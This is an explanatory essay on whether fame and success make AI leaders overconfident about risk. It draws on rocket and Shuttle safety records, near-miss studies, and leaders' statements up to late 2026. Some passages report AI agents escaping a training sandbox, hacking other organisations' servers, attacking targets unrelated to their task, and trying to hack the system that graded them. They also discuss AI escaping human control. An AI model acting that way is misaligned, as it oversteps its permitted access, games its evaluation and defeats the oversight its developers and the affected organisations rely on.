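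The board had also made Huang harder to replace before any of this began. Linda Ford of the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland told Forlini and Kahn that the board had no succession plan, and that a board struggles to stand firm when a company's leadership is built around one person. Nvidia had no chairman until Huang resigned, and as many as 60 people had reported directly to him. A ready successor would have made him easier to remove, even if he remained just as valuable as chief executive.

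These two cases are prominent partly because the boards backed down. Other well-known leaders, such as Travis Kalanick at Uber, have lost their jobs for good. OpenAI and Nvidia were also growing very quickly, and neither board cited a mistaken strategy as its reason for acting. The flattered executives in Park and colleagues' study became more likely to lose their jobs when their companies were doing badly, and neither Altman nor Huang has faced his board under those conditions.

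## What successful launches say about rare disasters

When an AI company releases a popular model and nothing terrible happens, its leader may take the success as proof of good judgment about risk as well as about products. But sales only measure whether people want a product. Suppose two models are equally useful, but criminals could use one of them to shut down a country's power grid. Until somebody does, both will sell equally well, so nobody can tell from the sales figures which one is dangerous.

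The absence of a disaster is better evidence of safety than sales are, but it is still weak evidence if disasters are rare. In Gervais and Odean's model of biased learning, frequent failures can correct a person's overconfidence. But a company could launch dozens of models without a catastrophe even if each launch carried a serious risk, so even a leader who weighs every result fairly would learn little from that record.

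### Thirty launches without a disaster

Surgeons face the same problem when an operation has gone well for every patient so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a formula called the rule of three. After n trials without a bad event, the chance of one in each trial could still be as high as 3/n, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval.

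If every trial has the same chance p of disaster, the chance of n safe trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p that makes such a run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Applying this rule to AI is an extrapolation, and the AI figures here are invented because nobody has measured the chance that launching a model leads to disaster. After 30 launches with no disaster, the upper limit on that chance is about 10% per launch. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 launches with no disaster, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

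The 10% is an upper limit and would be a poor best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises the objection that the rule becomes even more pessimistic when people combine several limits. Suppose a company worries about ten kinds of disaster and has seen none of them in 300 launches. Each kind has an upper limit of 1%, and adding them up gives 10%. But none of the 300 launches had a disaster of any kind, so the upper limit for all ten together is still 1%.

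The advice in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* is to start from everything one already knows about the risk, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". A simple way to do this is to treat the starting belief as if it came from earlier trials:

new estimate = (earlier disasters + new disasters) / (earlier trials + new trials)

Someone who estimates a 1% chance of disaster per launch, as firmly as if they had seen one disaster in 100 trials, should lower that estimate to 1 in 130, or about 0.8%, after 30 safe launches. This reduces the estimated risk by less than a quarter.

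| How firmly the person held the 1% estimate | Estimate after 30 safe launches |
|---|---|
| As if from 10 trials | 0.25% |
| As if from 100 trials | 0.77% |
| As if from 1,000 trials | 0.97% |

A leader whose 1% estimate was only a guess can therefore reasonably become much less worried after 30 safe launches. But such a rough guess leaves open risks of 10% or 20% as well as risks near zero, and the safe launches mainly make the very high figures less plausible. They provide little evidence about whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%.

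### When each model is more capable than the last

These calculations assume that every launch carries the same risk, which is doubtful if each new model can do things the last one couldn't. Suppose the first launch has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, and that chance grows by a tenth with every launch. The company still has an 85% chance of getting through 30 launches safely. By then, the next launch has a 1.7% chance of disaster, about three times the average of the previous 30, so even a leader who knew that average exactly would badly underestimate the next risk by relying on it.

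Rockets offer a rough comparison. Cross and Vesely point out in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new launch vehicles have failed much more often in their early flights than risk models predicted, because the models usually describe a mature vehicle whose early faults engineers have already fixed. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett compared 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1999. About 28% of the systems' first few launches failed to reach orbit, compared with 7% of all their launches.

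If a new AI model is more like a new rocket than another flight of an old one, its predecessors' safe record is weak evidence that it will be safe. The record can be more useful when the new design builds on the old one. The American Delta rocket grew out of the Thor, which failed in five of its ten launches in its first year. Engineers replaced the parts that had proved unreliable, and by Delta's first flight they had removed most of the hidden faults behind Thor's early failures. AI developers also reuse methods and safeguards from one model to the next, so past launches provide some evidence about those. They provide the least evidence about dangers from the new model's new abilities.

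### The Space Shuttle's first 24 flights

NASA had flown the Space Shuttle 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger broke apart in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

The safe flights could do little to settle that disagreement. The chance of 24 in a row was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. Someone who had thought both figures equally plausible should have raised their confidence in the managers' figure only from 50% to 56%. After the Challenger disaster, the same person should have considered the engineers' figure nearly 800 times more likely than the managers'.

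Even the engineers underestimated the shuttle's early risk. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used knowledge from 30 years of flights to recalculate that risk and found that it barely fell over the first 25 flights. An earlier, shorter version of Benjamin and colleagues' paper puts the risk on the first flight at about 1 in 12. At that level of risk, NASA had only about a 12% chance of completing 24 flights safely, so it had been lucky. The rule of three would have given an upper limit of 1 in 8, which is high enough to include that estimate.

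The flights had also produced warning signs. Hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets, in one case to a third of a seal's radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when engineers cut it a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers hadn't meant the seals to erode at all, and that nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight. He compared the officials' reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next".

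Benjamin and colleagues attribute the underestimates of risk behind the Challenger and 2003 Columbia accidents largely to overconfidence from earlier successes, along with poor checking of the risk models. But they didn't measure anyone's confidence. Feynman left open whether managers exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability for themselves or for outsiders, so the managers may not have believed their own estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure.

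### How people react to a lucky escape

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, partly through luck. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had been a success, a failure or a near miss. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as well as the successful one, and rated both differently from the manager who failed.

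In a second set of studies, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Their choice may therefore not have been ordinary updating, although an escape is slight evidence that the danger is small. The studies didn't test AI leaders, but a leader who reacted the same way could keep giving the same estimate of the risk while acting as if it had fallen.

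Near misses made even experts less cautious. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) studied members of the public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, both groups chose less flood insurance after a near miss, and sometimes none, despite having information from the researchers suggesting that the risk was high. People who had escaped an earlier storm by chance were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

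How people interpret a near miss can reverse its effect on the risks they take. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. Dillon's *Close encounters* attributes the difference to whether the event draws attention to the harm it could have done. For example, a homeowner whose house survives a hurricane undamaged might feel safe, but might feel vulnerable if a tree fell a metre from the bedroom.

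Real emergencies don't always produce the same complacency. Dillon describes a 1998 study by Dow and Cutter of people in South Carolina who had evacuated before a 1996 hurricane that struck North Carolina instead. When another hurricane approached later that year, the earlier false alarm had only a minor effect on their decisions. But those people had taken precautions that proved unnecessary. A company that launches despite a warning and avoids disaster is more like someone who stays at home, escapes harm and may conclude that precautions are pointless.

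### What launches can teach

The best argument for learning by launching is that real use exposes faults that nobody would find in the laboratory. Benjamin and colleagues found that the chance of losing a rocket typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers removed each hidden cause once a flight exposed it. If AI developers do the same, their later launches may be safer than one would estimate from the number of past launches alone.

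Most of these lessons came from rocket failures, though. The American Atlas failed ten times in its first 19 flights, which was tolerable only because a lost rocket is a limited loss. Safe flights alone did not make the Shuttle safer. Hamlin found that its risk fell in steps, mainly after its two fatal accidents, and sometimes rose when NASA gave up safety margin for performance. The risk also rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank and more debris began to hit the spacecraft.

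Failures in tests also give evidence about risk, and they do less damage than failures in flight. The Shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. Feynman inferred that the engineers were fixing problems, and he roughly estimated the remaining risk. He guessed that there would be at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, or a 1 in 500 chance per engine on each 500-second mission. Managers claimed 1 in 100,000 for the engines too.

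Heavy use of an AI model similarly tests for small, common faults. If a company checks a million conversations and finds no dangerous instructions, it can be 95% confident that the rate is no more than about three per million (the rule of three). But a billion conversations could still contain up to about 3,000 cases, and one of them might be enough for a disaster. The company also learns nothing about misuse that its checks can't detect.

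Waiting also does harm, since people go without a useful product and a less careful competitor may launch first. Suppose a launch has a 0.8% chance of disaster, and six months of further study would halve it. The delay is worthwhile if a disaster would do more than 250 times as much harm as the delay, because the study removes 0.4 percentage points of risk, or one chance in 250. A catastrophe that kills many people would easily meet that standard. But if the company does nothing useful with the six months, the delay still does harm without reducing the risk.

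### The records a leader would need

The idea of copying aviation comes from an AI policy article, *How to deal with an AI near-miss*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023). It recommends learning from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, an American scheme through which pilots and others report safety problems in confidence. Applied to AI launches, the evidence from rockets and near misses suggests that a company should record:

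- its estimate of the chance of each serious harm, before the launch
- what it will count as an incident, also before the launch
- every incident in testing and in use, and whether a safeguard or luck prevented harm
- how many people used the model, and what it could do that earlier models couldn't

Fixing the definition of failure in advance matters because people can make a safety record look better by changing what counts as a failure. The American aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. Feynman found that the Shuttle programme had come to count only a blade that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Writing down the estimate guards against flattering memories like those Huffman and colleagues found among shop managers.

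With such records, a leader could learn far more than the rule of three allows. Suppose that in six of 30 launches, attackers got past a model's first safeguard and the second one stopped them. If the second safeguard fails in one test out of 20, the estimated chance of disaster is:

6/30 × 1/20 = 1% per launch

Allowing for chance in the six incidents, the risk is roughly 0.4% to 2%, a much narrower range than "anything up to 10%". This assumes that beating the first safeguard doesn't make it easier to beat the second. If the same trick defeats both, the risk could be as high as 20%, so the company should test the second safeguard against attacks that have already defeated the first.

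Records also depend on people recognising near misses. In research on airlines described by Georgetown University, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley argue that success makes organisations complacent because they settle into routines and look less for improvements. Leaders may be able to counteract this complacency. Design World's *What Your Company Can Learn from NASA's Tragedies* (2014) reports that people at NASA recognised more near misses when the agency stressed a project's significance.

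Records of close calls are useful only if someone reads them. *NASA Revisits Space Shuttle Close Calls* reports that by 2005, near-catastrophic problems had occurred on at least one in ten Shuttle missions. In 1992, orbital debris had caused the type of wing damage that later destroyed Columbia. NASA began a programme to teach its staff about such close calls only after it lost Columbia. Wayne Hale, the deputy manager who proposed the programme, had been amazed at a conference by how many NASA people had never heard about the years of minor events that led to the Apollo 13 explosion.

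## How AI leaders' fame and stated views of risk have moved since ChatGPT

The people who run the main AI developers became far more famous after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and so did Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips they use. *TIME* magazine named OpenAI's Sam Altman its CEO of the Year in December 2023, a few weeks after his board dismissed and then reinstated him. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the structures of proteins. In December 2025 *TIME* made the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year, and its cover showed Altman, Hassabis and Huang alongside Elon Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and three others.

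Their companies grew too. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose almost twentyfold, from $5.9 billion in the last quarter before ChatGPT to $115.8 billion in the quarter it announced in November 2026. Its market value rose over those four years from about $420 billion to about $4 trillion. OpenAI reportedly took in about $28 million in 2022. In November 2025 Altman expected its annualised revenue (the current rate of sales extended over a full year) to pass $20 billion by the end of that year. Anthropic put its annualised revenue at more than $5 billion in August 2025, up from about $1 billion that January. Google's Gemini app, which did not exist in 2022, had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026, according to ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026).

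The five men became famous at different times. *Fortune* named Huang its Businessperson of the Year in 2017, and *TIME* named Musk its Person of the Year in 2021. Altman and Amodei were little known outside the technology industry before ChatGPT. If fame changes what people believe about themselves, the change since 2022 should be largest in Altman and Amodei and smallest in Musk.

If success has made AI leaders overconfident, they should now call AI less dangerous than they used to, trust themselves more to manage the danger, and make larger commitments to building AI. Nobody has measured overconfidence in any of these men before and after they became famous, so one can only compare what they have said and done in public. Public statements are a poor guide to private belief, as the research on letters to shareholders showed.

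### What they said before 2026

Four of the five had warned about AI, or called for research on its safety, years before ChatGPT.

| Leader | Before ChatGPT | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival (blog post, 2015) | The bad case is "lights out for all of us" (interview, January) | Superintelligence is close, and so far the world feels less strange than one might expect (essay, June) |
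| Amodei | Badly designed AI could cause accidents that researchers should study now (co-written paper, 2016) | 10–25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation (podcast, October) | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (conference, September) |
| Musk | AI is probably the biggest threat to humanity's existence (talk, 2014) | Developers should pause training of the most powerful models for six months (open letter, March) | 20% chance of "annihilation" (podcast, February) |
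| Hassabis | Researchers should work on making AI safe as well as capable (open letter, 2015) | The world should take the risks as seriously as climate change (newspaper interview, October) | The risk is not zero and probably not negligible (podcast, July) |
| Huang | – | Some people have an interest in frightening the public about AI (conference, February 2024) | Rejects the view that AI is too frightening for most companies to build (conference, June) |

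Altman came closest to the pattern one would expect from growing overconfidence. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before a release would be "disastrous". But that was a change of mind about regulation, and someone can oppose licensing while still thinking the danger is serious. In a calmer essay in June 2025, he still listed the alignment problem, getting AI systems to act as people really want over the long term, as the first thing to solve.

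The others moved less. Amodei's 25% was the top of his earlier range, though he was answering a vaguer question. Musk had said 10–20% in 2024, so his 20% was not a decrease. Hassabis has declined to give a number. Huang has said less on the subject, but he seems never to have shared the others' fears, so his scepticism is weak evidence that success changed him.

### The warnings of 2026

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay on the dangers of powerful AI. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) reports that he also criticised AI "doomerism", which he thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and often used exaggerated language. But Amodei (2026) wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". He added that AI might advance more slowly than he expected, or that some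 or all of the dangers might never appear.

By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states.

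Altman agreed the same day that companies needed to "pace the frontier", and Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Altman also accepted in an interview with *Fortune* that AI could escape human control (Umoh, *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*). Hassabis, who moved that August from running Google DeepMind to chairing it, had spoken more about timing. He said that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work, was "close at hand".

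Huang disagreed. In a CBS interview covered in Hong (2026), *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, he said there is "a 0% chance" that 2030 will bring the end of the world. He called the predictions irresponsible and unscientific. He also said that safety concerns were legitimate, that companies should put engineers to work on safety and verification, and that they should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should".

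Taken literally, 0% would be extreme overprecision, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can change the mind of someone who starts at zero. But people often say "zero chance" when they mean a chance too small to worry about, and a television interview doesn't require a precise forecast.

Huang's claim also covers only the period to 2030. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at 10%. If that risk were spread evenly over the ten years, about 4 percentage points of it would fall before the end of 2030, compared with roughly zero in Huang's estimate. Someone could accept Huang's figure for 2030 and still worry a great deal about 2035.

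On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they gave keeping people in control as their reason both to continue building AI and to limit it. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, than give up humanity's control over its future.

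The suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Lower is better, and a model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until someone sets that first limit, a company can support the proposal without giving anything up. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some gains in reasoning.

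Altman and Amodei, who gained the most fame after 2022, sounded more alarmed in late 2026 than they had a year earlier. That counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which success makes leaders think the danger is small. It doesn't rule out overconfidence, because leaders can believe AI is very dangerous and still overrate their ability to manage the danger.

### Trusting one's own company to build it

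The idea that one's own company should build a dangerous technology is older than the leaders' fame. In May 2015, Altman wrote in an email to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The two founded OpenAI with others that December. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, partly over how to develop AI safely. Musk started xAI in 2023, the year he signed the letter asking for a pause, and argued that an AI built above all to find the truth would be safer.

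In each case the founders thought they could do better than existing companies. Only one company can be the most careful, so they can't all be right to think they are. Moore and Healy would call this mistake overplacement. But OpenAI and Anthropic both predate ChatGPT, so the fame that followed it can't have produced the belief that led to their founding, though it may have strengthened that belief.

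OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Hassabis has argued for an international research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

Huang accused Amodei in June 2025 of believing AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei replied that he had never said anything like that and called the charge an outrageous lie. His September 2026 essay makes a more modest argument. He wrote that if careful companies do not build AI, humanity loses the benefits or authoritarian governments get the technology instead. He said Anthropic has therefore tried to show that a company can be careful and still succeed, in the hope that others will compete on safety. This argument does not require Anthropic to be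 the only good developer, but it does depend on the company staying careful while it competes. Critics doubt that any company with so much at stake will do so.

Altman's answers to questions about trust may show growing confidence in himself. When a Bloomberg journalist asked him in June 2023 why people should trust someone with so much power, he replied, "You shouldn't." He added that it was important that the board could fire him, which it did five months later. When an interviewer asked in September 2026 why the world should trust OpenAI to do the right thing, he tried to give a reason. Marcus (2026), in *Sam Altman says trust me*, thought the earlier answer was better and wrote that he had no confidence Altman would put humanity first. But two replies to journalists are weak evidence of a change, and a chief executive who told the public in 2026 not to trust his company would have alarmed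 its customers and staff.

Other evidence points the opposite way. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators in, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. People sure of their judgment would have less reason to invite outsiders to check it, although a company may also do so to reassure the public. Altman and Brockman went further in November, writing that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding.

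Amodei seems more hopeful about what good management can achieve. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's essays open by asserting, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out very well if everyone does their job. The objection is partly fair, but that condition is demanding, and Amodei has spent much of 2026 saying that companies and governments are not yet meeting it. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

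Huang trusts the industry as a whole. He treats safety mainly as an engineering problem and thinks governments should enforce existing law before writing new rules. Marcus calls this a Pollyanna view, because companies short of cash have a strong reason to release a product before it is safe. Huang does not have to trust his own company to make a model safe, since Nvidia mainly sells chips to the companies that build the models.

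### Commitments that run ahead of revenue

AI leaders have committed more money. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, almost nine times the $20 billion in annualised revenue he expected by the end of 2025. He also expected revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. To reach $200 billion in five years, revenue would have to grow by about 58% a year.

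That same month, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres, about ten times its annualised revenue in August. Alphabet, Google's parent, planned to spend $91 billion to $93 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, up from about $31 billion in 2022 but still less than a quarter of its revenue. Nvidia said in September 2025 that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, one of the largest users of its chips. These sums cover different periods, and companies can renegotiate or cancel some of them, so comparing them doesn't show which leaders are boldest.

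Altman and Amodei have both defended their plans. Altman argued that OpenAI was more likely to suffer from having too little computing power than too much, and said that if the company was badly wrong, it should fail without a government rescue. Amodei told a conference in December 2025 that data centres take so long to build that nobody could predict Anthropic's revenue accurately enough to know how much capacity to buy. He said that he was planning cautiously and that some competitors were taking too much risk.

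Overconfidence could explain the leaders' larger commitments, but so could revenue that had grown many times over. Relative to revenue, the commitments may not have grown at all. Altman was making bets far larger than OpenAI's sales before most people had heard of him. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI sold almost nothing, and OpenAI reportedly lost about $540 million in 2022 on $28 million of revenue.

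His past success also makes the bets hard to judge. A prediction in 2022 that OpenAI's annualised revenue would pass $20 billion within about three years would have sounded wildly overconfident. A leader who was right about that has good reason to trust their own forecasts more, up to a point. Growth of 58% a year would be slow by OpenAI's past standards but extremely fast for a company with $100 billion in sales.

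### Models released and models held back

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all held back language models before ChatGPT. OpenAI took nine months in 2019 to release the full version of GPT-2 because it worried about misuse. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but did not release it as a product for the general public. Within four months of ChatGPT's launch, Anthropic had released Claude and Google had released its chatbot Bard.

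Competition explains that change better than overconfidence does. Anthropic and Google both sped up immediately in response to a rival's success, not their own, and before fame could have had much effect on their leaders. Safety reporting also slipped later. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI released Grok 4 without safety reports, which they published afterward. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not at the frontier.

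In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to hold back again. OpenAI said in August that it would slow work on its Astra model because of concerns about cyberattacks. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. By then, however, it had released GPT-6 Astra, which Marcus says is harder to monitor than its predecessor. He takes the release as evidence that OpenAI will compromise on safety to win press attention and market share.

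Anthropic delayed its next round of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted better security for the model and better alignment before it started. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in a second essay, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as a sequel to his September call. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his argument that this is a long time in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

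A six-week delay and a pause in one month are small next to the dangers Amodei and Altman describe. Anthropic has also gone back and forth on whether it is worth slowing down alone, as Berkowitz notes. Still, both companies gave up some time, and their leaders would have had little reason to do so if they thought they had the danger under control. Google's models were also late in 2026, and *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) links the company's restructuring to model delays and the departure of well-known staff. But a delay is evidence of caution only if the company chose it for safety.

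### New evidence about the models

The simplest explanation for the louder warnings is that AI became more dangerous. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI had hacked into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Days later, Anthropic said that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, adds that some observers say people had switched off some of the safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

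Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He thinks more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He also says a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He put the chance of catastrophe as high as 25% that year, so his 2026 call to slow down reflects a new view of what extra time could achieve as well as of the danger.

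The timing fits this explanation well, and so does the reaction of people who were not famous. In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) names Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist among the signatories, but most were ordinary staff whose fame had not changed. If they and their leaders became worried at the same time, fame probably had little to do with it. However, the signatories chose to sign, so they may not be typical of their colleagues.

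Huang reached a different conclusion from much of the same public evidence, but neither side necessarily reasoned badly. A run of incidents might, for example, be three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. In that case, someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 20% should raise it to 43%, while someone who had put it at 0.1% should raise it only to 0.3%. Both become more worried, but their estimates end up further apart. The incidents don't show whose starting estimate was better, for much the same reason that a run of safe launches doesn't.

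### Competition and commercial interest

Leaders can believe AI is very dangerous, judge their own abilities correctly and still race to build it. Suppose five competing companies together create a 10% chance of disaster. If one stops alone, the chance falls only to 9% and that company loses its business. If all five slow down, the chance falls to 4% and none falls behind the others. A leader who knew these figures might keep racing while campaigning for an agreement, much as Altman and Amodei have done.

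Leaders can be overconfident about what would happen without them. A leader who believes their company is the most careful may think that stopping alone would raise the risk to 12%, because less careful competitors would take its place. That leader could then see continuing as a duty. Outsiders can't tell whether the 12% estimate is sound, and each of the five leaders has an obvious reason to believe it.

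Umoh notes that the limits Amodei proposed in September depended on the whole industry, and argues that a warning must eventually change what a company does. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI could each cite a delay of their own, but the larger steps still needed an agreement. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, careful companies will fall behind.

Critics think the warnings serve the companies that issue them. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was arguing for ending open-source AI, which anyone can download and change, and concentrating power in Anthropic. Quartz had described Amodei's January warning as coming from "a podium built out of venture capital". A warning that a product could transform civilisation also advertises it. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation for its own benefit, and says the company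 has tried to put caution ahead of speed and profit.

Huang went further and said the AI leaders were asking for relief from existing laws, not for more laws. He is partly right, since Amodei says his own plan for companies to agree on a slower pace is legally difficult without government support. But Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, also asked for a new national law that would require tests of the most advanced models and let the government block unsafe ones.

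Huang has a commercial interest too, because a slowdown could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips and Heck wants the government to stop sales of the most advanced ones to China. Musk also has a commercial reason to endorse Amodei, since Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres. Every leader's position suits his company in some way, so the convenience of a statement is weak evidence about whether it is true. Commercial interest alone explains the pauses less well, because they slow a company's work, but it may accept a short delay to protect its reputation or to make stricter regulation of its rivals more likely.

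### Politics and statements made for effect

The leaders' public views have also followed the political mood. Altman called for licences when senators of both parties were asking for regulation, and warned against government approval under an administration that wanted to beat China. The mood changed again in September 2026. Coxon's resignation caused an outcry, and Marcus quotes a report of a Politico poll in which nearly two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Amodei published his call to slow down three days after Coxon's warning made the news.

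Public pressure probably affected the timing and perhaps the tone, but it cannot explain everything, because Amodei had warned of real danger in January and signed the employees' statement in July. President Donald Trump also still opposed a slowdown, saying existing laws were enough and writing on social media, "Whoever wins AI, WINS." Calling for a slowdown meant disagreeing with Trump, while Huang's view was close to his, and Nvidia depends on the government for export licences. But Huang had been complaining about frightening talk since at least early 2024, so this doesn't show that he adopted his view to please Trump.

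People also speak differently to different audiences. Altman wrote hopefully about superintelligence on his blog in June 2025, and in September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for advanced AI. Marcus distrusts confidence on every side. In one article, he rejected Altman's and Huang's reassurances and called speculative Senator Bernie Sanders's claim that AI is probably more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

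Statements about risk are harder to dismiss as performance when the speaker gives something up by making them. Altman and Amodei gave up very little by signing the 2023 statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, and both went on building larger models. A company that delays a model gives its competitors time to gain on it. The events of autumn 2026 are therefore better evidence of real worry than anything the two men had said in 2023, although outsiders have only the companies' own word for how much the delays hurt them.
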